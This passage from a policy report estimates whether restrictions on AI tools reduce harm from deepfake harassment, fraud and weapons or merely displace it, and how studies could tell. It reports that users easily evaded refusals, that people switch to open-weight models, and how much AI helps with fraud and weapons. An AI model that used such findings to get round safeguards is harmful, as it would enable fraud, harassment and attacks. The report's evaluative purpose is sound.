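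The same reasoning suggests that a second restriction on a tool will achieve less than the first. Suppose casual users cause half the harm at the start. The first restriction would remove 49% of the harm, and casual users would cause about a fifth of what is left. An identical second restriction would then remove 30% of the remaining harm.

Displacement is also much more likely to be malign among committed users. Total harm from casual users would rise only if the alternative were more than 4.5 times as harmful as the original tool (0.9/0.2). For committed users the threshold is 1.25 (0.5/0.4). An alternative that much worse is quite possible, for instance a forum that ignores victims' requests to remove pictures.

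### Fraud

Limits on cold medicines closed small drug laboratories without measurably reducing drug use. Restrictions on AI could similarly stop some beginners from committing fraud while gangs continue.

How much a beginner loses without AI depends on what they use instead. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) compares the 54% of people who clicked on Heiding and colleagues' AI-written emails with the 12% who clicked on ordinary scam emails. Someone who goes back to ordinary emails therefore has an r of about 0.22, while someone who can write as well as an expert has an r of 1. The paper also describes a 2018 experiment that used older machine learning to pick targets and write to them, and between 30% and 66% clicked. A fraudster who could build such a system would lose little without a chatbot, but few beginners have that skill.

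If beginners evade a restriction in a fifth of their attempts and switch methods in another two-fifths, the restriction's effect depends on what they switch to. It removes 71% of their harm if they always go back to ordinary emails, and 42% if they always move to another chatbot that works 95% as well.

Gangs are harder to affect. If 40% of their activity evades the restriction and the other 60% moves to another AI tool, again with an r of 0.95, the restriction removes 3% of their activity. Gressel and colleagues found that the syndicates run their own software teams, including AI specialists, who could presumably set up an open-weight model for hundreds of workers.

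Even taking every AI tool away from scam gangs might not reduce fraud much, because they could force more people to work for them instead. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), a study of whether AI models will run a scam themselves, cites UN investigators' estimate that gangs have forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked people to work in online scams.

No statistics divide fraud losses between beginners and gangs. On these assumptions, if beginners caused a tenth of the losses from fraud that uses a particular chatbot, restricting that chatbot would remove about 7% of those losses, even if every beginner who switched found another chatbot. If beginners caused half, it would remove about 22%. The percentage reduction in all fraud losses would be smaller, because much fraud uses no AI.

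### Weapons

Randomised trials give an estimate of r for weapons. If a restriction stopped everyone from using AI and they all fell back on web search (e = 0 and s = 1), the share of successes it removed would be 1 − r, where r is 1 divided by the factor by which AI multiplies the chance of success. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial estimated that factor at 1.42 for a typical task, so r is 0.70 and the restriction would remove about 30% of successes. The table repeats the calculation for their other estimates.

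| Estimate from the laboratory trial | Factor for AI | r | Change in successes after a perfect restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical task, central estimate | 1.42 | 0.70 | falls by 30% |
| Typical task, low end of the interval | 0.74 | 1.35 | rises by 35% |
| Typical task, high end of the interval | 2.62 | 0.38 | falls by 62% |
| All three core tasks, central estimate | 1.32 | 0.76 | falls by 24% |
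| All three core tasks, raw completion rates | 0.79 | 1.27 | rises by 27% |

Taken literally, the raw rates imply that refusing people AI would make them more likely to succeed, but the rates are based on only nine successes in all. A safer conclusion is that refusal would not reduce their success rate.

AI also saved time in an eight-week trial, where people with it succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier than people without it. Restricting AI would delay an attacker by about that long, which matters little to someone patient.

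The estimate for work on a computer is much larger. Zhang and colleagues found that AI multiplied novices' accuracy by 4.16, which gives an r of 0.24, or 76% fewer correct answers without AI. If 4.16 is an odds ratio, as seems likely, the fall is between about half and two-thirds for novices who would get 10% to 30% right alone. A real attempt needs both planning and laboratory work, so the effect of a restriction on a complete attempt depends on which of the two stops more people.

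The assumption that nobody evades the restriction matters even more than the choice of trial. If everyone either evades it or falls back on search, it removes a share (1 − e)(1 − r) of successes, where e is the share of attempts that evade it and r is the success rate with search divided by the rate with AI. Most of Zhang and colleagues' participants had little trouble getting past refusals. If nine-tenths of attempts evaded a refusal, it would remove 3% of successes instead of 30%. Switching to an open-weight model would have much the same effect as evading a refusal. If nobody evaded the restriction and half of those it stopped gave up, it would remove 65%.

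These figures cover only a change of tool, but attackers can also switch to a different kind of attack. Terrorists did this after airports installed metal detectors, and by some estimates more people died as a result. Someone who can't make a biological weapon may use a gun or a bomb. That could kill far fewer people than an epidemic but is far more likely to work, so it isn't obvious which does more expected harm per attempt. In that case, a restriction mainly prevents rare, enormous losses. A 30% cut in successful biological attacks would be almost impossible to observe, but it could therefore be worth more than an 80% cut in a lesser harm.

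### Where the analogy breaks down

Unlike guns and chemicals, software can be copied without limit. A drug maker needs new ingredients for every batch, so closing one supplier can cause a shortage, but a person who has downloaded an AI model can keep using it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of people, with just under 15 million downloads since late 2022. Removing them from the sites that host them would stop new downloads but leave the existing copies. Apps that Apple and Google removed from their stores also kept working on Tech Transparency Project's test phones. One person with a copy can make images for a whole forum, so casual users don't need the skill to run a model themselves.

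Restricting a model after release looks less effective for open-weight models, and more effective for hosted ones, than the gun and drug cases suggest. The US assault weapons ban left older guns in circulation, but users hold no copies of a hosted model, and its provider can change it for everyone at once. AI Forensics found that the share of revealing images from Grok's public account fell sharply within about two weeks, far sooner than any gun law could change the guns people own.

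The pace of change is another difference. Household gas had the same alternatives in 1975 as in 1963, but AI tools change within months, so forecasts soon go out of date. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes modelling from 2022 in which AI matched human experts at phishing only under optimistic assumptions about its abilities, with 30% of people clicking. Two years later, AI did match human experts, with 54% of people clicking.

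As the best AI improves, web search and photo editing fall further behind, so r for these older methods falls and a restriction that sends people back to them prevents more misuse. If AI ever helped novices in the laboratory as much as it already does on a computer, a perfect restriction would remove about 76% of successes instead of 30%. Hong and colleagues warn against using their mid-2025 results as an estimate of the worst case. But open-weight models are improving too, which raises r for anyone who can switch to one.

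When a substitute becomes as good as the original, r reaches 1 and a restriction removes only the share of harm from people who give up, 1 − e − s. On the figures assumed above, that is 70% for casual harassers, down from the original 80%, and 10% for committed ones. Improvements in rival tools therefore lower the estimate for casual users only slightly. Rival tools becoming easier to find and use would affect it more, because that raises s.

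AI also lets one person act on a scale that older methods did not allow. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) records that over 11 days Grok published about 23,000 sexualized images that probably showed minors, or one every 41 seconds. Someone who could make 50 fake images in an evening with AI might manage two by hand. Even if each handmade image did as much harm as an AI one, the total harm from that person would fall by 96%. Restrictions that push people back to older methods therefore look better than the firearm studies suggest, because an attacker who swaps a gun for a knife can still attack just as often.

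Scale also concentrates harm among fewer people, so each one who evades a restriction does more of it. If 5% of users make half the images and all of them get round a restriction, it can remove at most half the harm, even if everyone else gives up. Fraud could become similarly concentrated if AI takes over whole conversations from scam workers. Losing the AI would then hurt a gang that had dismissed its workers far more than one that had kept them, but a few gangs running their own models could do the work that now takes thousands of people. With biological weapons, a single person who evades the restriction and succeeds could do more harm than everyone it stopped would have done.

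## What evidence would show that a restriction reduced harm

Better estimates of e, s and r will have to come from studies of actual AI restrictions, and those studies must be able to produce evidence against a restriction as well as for it. The table lists five tests, roughly in order of how much failing each one weakens a study.

| Test | Result that supports reduction | Result that supports displacement |
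|---|---|---|
| Count total harm by any method, such as victims or losses | The total falls below its expected level | The total stays at its expected level although use of the restricted tool falls |
| Track older methods and rival tools over the same period | They stay level, or rise by much less than harm from the tool falls | They rise by about as much, soon after the restriction starts |
| Compare with an unaffected group, ideally with different start dates in different places | Harm falls after each start date, and only where the restriction applies | Total harm moves alike in both groups, but substitutes grow faster where the restriction applies |
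| Follow up for longer than substitutes take to arrive | The gap between the groups lasts | The gap closes within months |
| Publish a prediction beforehand | Harm falls by about the predicted amount | The substitute that researchers named in advance rises |

A study can find both, if the total falls while the substitutes rise by a smaller amount.

No published study of an AI restriction seems to pass all five tests. Two studies of age limits on the internet come closer, but they fail different tests.

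Since January 2023, more than 20 US states have required pornography sites to check visitors' ages. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared Google searches in states with such laws to synthetic controls built from states without them. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied were down 51%. Searches for the largest site that did not comply were up 48%, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, were up 24%. The researchers registered their preferred method in advance. They also tried other reasonable methods, and the preprint, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), reports that the results held across 3,200 estimates.

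This study tracks substitutes, has a comparison group and tests a published prediction. But it doesn't measure harm. Google's figures don't include searchers' ages, so they can't show whether fewer children saw pornography. The three-month follow-up is also short.

We also can't subtract one percentage from the other, because Google reports searches relative to a peak instead of as counts. The rise at the site that ignored the laws would offset 94% of the fall at the other site if the two were equally popular, but 47% if the first site was half as popular as the second. Lang and colleagues think total consumption probably fell.

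Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) describes how eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, will assess the law. eSafety surveyed more than 4,000 parents and children in the weeks before the law took effect, and plans five waves of surveys over two years. It will also link the answers of families who agree to school test results and medical records, so it can measure wellbeing as well as use.

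The law covers the whole country, so there is no unaffected group to compare against. eSafety will compare children who follow the rules with children who don't, but those groups probably differ in other ways. It also expects about half the sample to drop out at each wave. If the survey before the law was the first of five waves, only about 250 of 4,000 people would remain in the last.

### Measuring total harm

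Australia's early results depend heavily on the outcome researchers choose. According to eSafety, the share of under-16s with a social media account fell by about a fifth in the first three months, from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell by about a twentieth, from 85.9% to 81.5%. The CADE Project's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership* reports that children said they used messaging services and online games more.

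For AI, the outcome should be something like the number of people depicted in faked sexual images, however they were made, or total losses to fraud. Official records of these harms are incomplete. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the losses reported to the FBI, which implies that the reports cover about 14% of the total. If that share rose to 16%, reported losses would rise by about 14% even if actual losses stayed the same. A new restriction often brings publicity that encourages victims to come forward, so reported harm could rise while actual harm falls.

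Recording practices can change as well. According to the FBI, phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while phishing complaints from all ages fell by about a third. Phishing of older people is very unlikely to have grown 17-fold in two years, so the bureau probably changed how it collected or sorted complaints. Asking a random sample of people the same questions every year avoids both problems, but only for harms common enough to show up in the sample.

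A count of victims can also hide a change in how much each one suffers. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing classes displacement as malign if it concentrates crime on fewer victims or moves it to more vulnerable people. If a ban on one image tool halved the number of people targeted but left the rest with ten times as many pictures each, counting victims would wrongly suggest that harm had fallen, though the total number of pictures had risen fivefold.

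### Substitutes and comparison groups

Researchers can estimate a restriction's net effect by counting harm from the restricted tool, harm from its substitutes, and harm in a comparison country where the restriction does not apply. For example, if harm in the comparison country grew by 10%, they would assume that both kinds of harm would have grown by 10% in the restricted country without the restriction.

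| Victims in the restricted country | Before | After | Expected without the restriction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted tool | 1,000 | 400 | 1,100 | −700 |
| Rival tools and older methods | 500 | 800 | 550 | +250 |
| Total | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,650 | −450 |

A simple before-and-after count would suggest that the restriction prevented 300 cases and that half of the fall came from cases moving elsewhere. The comparison raises the estimate to 450 cases prevented, with 36% of the fall coming from cases moving elsewhere.

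The calculation fails if the comparison group includes displaced users or people the restriction deters. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson suggest drawing two rings around the target area. The inner ring catches any spillover, and the outer ring, which the restriction should not affect, provides the comparison. Online, the inner ring is whatever users can most easily switch to, wherever it is based. A rival image tool is a poor comparison for a restricted one because refused users may switch to it. People in a country where the restriction doesn't apply are a better comparison. X's ban on swimwear images of real people covered only countries where such images are illegal, which would have allowed this comparison, but nobody seems to have published counts by country.

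VPNs can distort even a comparison between places. Someone who uses a VPN in a state with an age-check law may appear to be searching from another state. Their searches then disappear from the first state's figures and may be counted in the comparison group.

A study is much stronger when places adopt a restriction on different dates, because coincidence is a poor explanation if harm falls after ten different dates in ten places. Places that adopt it late can also serve as the comparison for those that adopt it early, as in the studies of handgun waiting periods and limits on cold medicines.

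With little extra effort, AI companies could produce such evidence by switching on a new safeguard in different countries a few weeks apart, in random order. Some people would go without protection slightly longer, so this method suits safeguards that a company would have introduced in stages anyway. Randomizing by account instead would give a larger sample, but a determined user with several accounts could switch to one without the safeguard.

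### Follow-up and published predictions

Attacks on websites recovered within six weeks of the first police takedown, while methamphetamine purity took up to 18 months to recover after the 1995 shortage. If an AI model's hacking help is limited, the substitute may be an open-weight model that arrives six or seven months later, and people then need time to find it and set it up. A three-month study would measure the effect near its peak, so 18 months seems a safer minimum. If total harm is back at its expected level by then and people still rarely use the restricted tool, the harm has probably moved to other methods.

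Long follow-up can also reveal benefits that build slowly, for example because fewer people ever start. eSafety thinks some of the Australian law's effects could take five to ten years to appear, well after its study ends. But more of the other things that affect the results change during a longer study, so the comparison group matters even more.

Without a published prediction, a restriction's supporters can interpret almost any result as evidence that it worked. Even if harm rises, they can say that it would otherwise have risen more. A useful prediction includes the outcome to be measured, the date of measurement, the size of fall that would count as success, and the substitute whose use is most likely to grow.

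For a ban on a public image tool, researchers might predict that the number of victims will fall by at least 20% within a year, compared with countries without the ban, and that visits to "undressing" websites will rise by less than 5%. A 40% rise in those visits that began in the first week and occurred only in countries with the ban would be good evidence of displacement, while the same rise everywhere would mean the market was growing. The study of forums after MrDeepfakes closed could not distinguish displacement from market growth.

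### How many events a study needs

Even a well-designed study can miss a real effect if it has too few events. Suppose researchers count N events before a restriction and expect a share d fewer in an equal period afterwards. If the events are independent, the variance of a count is about equal to the count itself, so the difference between two counts of about N has a standard deviation of √(2N). To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the expected drop must be about 2.8 times as large as that standard deviation:

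d × N = 2.8 × √(2N), so N ≈ 16/d²

The table uses the unrounded figure of 15.7.

| Drop in total harm | Events needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 157,000 |
| 5% | about 6,300 |
| 10% | about 1,600 |
| 20% | about 390 |
| 50% | about 63 |

These are minimums, because real events are seldom independent. One gang can cause hundreds of frauds in a month and then stop. If the variance of the count is four times the value used in the formula, researchers need four times as many events, or about 25,000 to detect a 5% drop. A comparison group of equal size doubles the requirement, because its count also varies by chance.

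Collecting more events does not help with variation that affects all of them together. If fraud varies by about 10% from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, comparing one year with the next can reliably detect only a drop of about 40% or more, however many victims there are. To detect a smaller drop, researchers need several years of earlier data or a comparison group that varies in the same way.

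Financial losses vary more than the number of victims because a few people lose a great deal. About a tenth of the people who complained to the FBI about crimes involving cryptocurrency in 2025 had lost more than $100,000 each. A study of fraud should therefore report the number of victims as well as the losses.

### When the total does not change

When AI is involved in only some cases of a harm, a restriction's effect on the total is much harder to detect. If AI is involved in a share *a* of all cases and a restriction prevents a share *q* of those, the total falls by *a* × *q*. In the FBI's figures for romance and other confidence scams in 2025, 2.7% of complaints mentioned AI, so preventing half of those would reduce total complaints by about 1.4%. Detecting that reduction would take about 86,000 complaints a year, but the bureau received 23,159.

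Only 626 complaints mentioned AI, so a halving would be easy to detect. But that count would also fall if scammers went back to hand-written messages and cheated just as many people. A count of all complaints would include those scams, but it is too large and noisy to show the restriction's effect.

The true share of romance scams that use AI is probably much higher than 2.7%. If it were 50%, a restriction that prevented half of those scams would reduce the total by 25%, and about 250 complaints a year would be enough to show the drop. Whether complaint data can show a restriction's effect therefore depends on this share, which nobody has measured.

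An unchanged total might mean that everyone switched to an equally harmful method, or that AI was only a small part of the harm, as with the suicide prevention sites where the restricted method caused about 5% of all suicides. To tell which, researchers should compare AI's share of the harm with the study's margin of error. If AI accounts for 3% of cases and the margin is 5% either way, the study couldn't detect even a restriction that prevented all of those cases. If AI accounts for 60% with the same margin, an unchanged total is strong evidence that people who lost the tool did about as much harm without it.

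Researchers can often improve their chances of detecting a reduction in harm by choosing a narrower outcome. Faked sexual images, whether made with AI or by hand, are a better measure than all sexual harassment, because AI probably accounts for a large share of them. The outcome still has to be broad enough to include harm from the methods people would likely switch to.

### Attacks too rare to count

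Attacks that kill large numbers of people are too rare for these methods to work. If they happened once every ten years on average, researchers would need about 630 years of data before a restriction and another 630 years after it to show that it had halved their frequency. Researchers have to study the steps that lead to an attack instead.

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) offers a way to organise this evidence by dividing the likelihood that people will misuse an AI system for a particular harm into three stages. Goldstein worked at Georgetown University and Sastry at OpenAI, which sells the kind of system the framework assesses.

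In the plausibility stage, specialists try to get the system to do the harmful task, often before release. Success shows that the system can do it, but failure proves little because a better prompt or extra software might have worked.

The performance stage covers how well, cheaply and reliably the system does the task compared with other tools. Goldstein and Sastry describe a 2023 exercise in which university students got chatbots to suggest four viruses or bacteria that might cause a pandemic. Policymakers and the media took notice, but nobody had checked whether a search engine would have done as well. Uplift trials that compare a system with internet search belong to this stage.

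The last stage, observed use, covers who misuses the system, for what, and how often. Experts might worry that terrorists will use a chatbot to design a new chemical weapon, then find that the terrorists use it to plan travel and timing instead. Similarly, in the 1980s, US officials feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the problem that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide.

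The framework estimates the risk of misuse, but researchers can also use it to evaluate a restriction by repeating each stage with the restriction in place. Specialists would check whether the restricted system still gives dangerous help. A trial would then compare people who have the unrestricted system with people who have the restricted one and every other available tool. If the second group did much worse, the restriction would be reducing what attackers can achieve. If it did about as well, the group would have found a substitute for the unrestricted system.

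GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* reports that the main obstacle to running such trials is finding skilled staff, especially people who can manage the operation, rather than money. It also advises AI companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, and to consider which results would trigger their use.

Failed and abandoned attempts are more common than successful attacks, so researchers have more to count. Hospitals and airlines already record near misses and harmless errors alongside accidents, and Goldstein and Sastry suggest that records of AI misuse could draw on this practice. If police in several countries uncovered ten plots a year in total, ten years of records would contain 100 plots, enough to detect a drop of about 40%.

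Records used to judge a restriction would have to include plots that did not involve AI. If the number of plots stayed the same after the restriction but fewer of them involved AI, plotters had probably switched to other methods. A fall in the plots that AI companies detect would be much weaker evidence of reduced harm, since plotters may have moved to open-weight models that no company monitors. The plots that police uncover are also unrepresentative, because the most careful plotters are the least likely to be caught.

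### Data that researchers cannot get

Companies and police forces hold or could easily collect much of the evidence that these tests need, but they publish little of it.

| Who holds it | Unpublished data | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | What users do after a refusal, closed accounts that seem to return, and the date of each change to a safeguard | Evasion (e) |
| App stores and payment firms | Weekly sales of rival tools in each country | Switching (s) |
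| Police | Every tool found on suspects' devices, including older ones | Switching, and AI's share of the harm |
| Social media platforms | Reports of faked images, how many people saw them, and how long they stayed up | Harm per attempt (r) |
| Banks | Confirmed frauds by date and payment method, including those that victims never reported to the police | Total harm |

Platforms could easily publish the dates when they change their safeguards. They rarely document internal changes in detail, as Lang and colleagues point out, so a researcher can mistake the effect of a new search algorithm for the effect of a law. X's series of partial limits on Grok presents the same problem.

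A company closes more accounts when it gets better at finding misuse, so the number of closed accounts means little without an estimate of how much misuse the company misses. In 2024, Goldstein and Sastry noted that no outside body verified whether companies would catch particular kinds of misuse. Independent testers could estimate the detection rate by running harmless test accounts that imitate misuse and counting how many the company finds.

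Police data also need to go back further. The FBI did not label complaints as AI-related before 2025, so researchers can't use that label to evaluate earlier restrictions.

Recent laws will make some of this material available. Since October 2025, the European Union's Digital Services Act has allowed researchers approved by a national regulator to request unpublished data from the largest online platforms and search engines. They could ask X for data on faked images, for example, but the rule doesn't cover most AI companies or smaller "undressing" websites. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, which will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. The law defines these incidents mainly as catastrophic harm and loss of control, so the summaries will include almost nothing about everyday fraud or harassment.

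Australia's evaluation gives approved academics access to sensitive records with names removed. The regulator, eSafety, may check their papers for factual errors and confidential details but cannot stop publication, whatever the findings. A similar agreement could cover refusal logs from several AI companies, which would let researchers see whether misuse that disappears from one company's product turns up in another's.

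### The cost to lawful users

A study should also measure what lawful users lose, most directly by counting the lawful requests a safeguard blocks. Suppose a tool gets a million requests, of which 1,000 are misuse, and a filter blocks 90% of the misuse and 1% of everything else. It stops 900 harmful requests and 9,990 lawful ones, or about 11 lawful requests for each harmful one. If half of the blocked misusers then do the same harm with another tool, the filter blocks about 22 lawful requests for each harm it prevents.

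Researchers who measure only use can also mistake a drop in lawful use for success. Many of the people who stopped searching for the pornography site that checked ages were presumably adults whom the law allowed to visit it. Some lost access to something lawful, while others moved from the site that obeyed the law to one that didn't and had fewer safeguards.

Efforts to prevent evasion can also burden people who have never used the restricted tool. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that governments may be tempted to ban VPNs because VPNs make age checks easy to avoid, although many employees need them to connect to their employers' systems. It also describes a proposed California law that would apply age rules to every operating system, including free ones such as Linux. Measures like these might lower e, but a study that surveyed only the tool's users would miss their effects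 on everyone else.

A restriction can harm the people it is meant to protect. According to the CADE Project, the share of parents in Australia who did not know that their child had used social media in the previous four weeks rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. eSafety found that a small proportion of children had more difficulty communicating or felt less connected to their friends, while others felt safer and under less pressure to be online. Children who hide their use may also be less likely to tell a parent when something goes wrong, and the number of accounts would not reflect the resulting harm.
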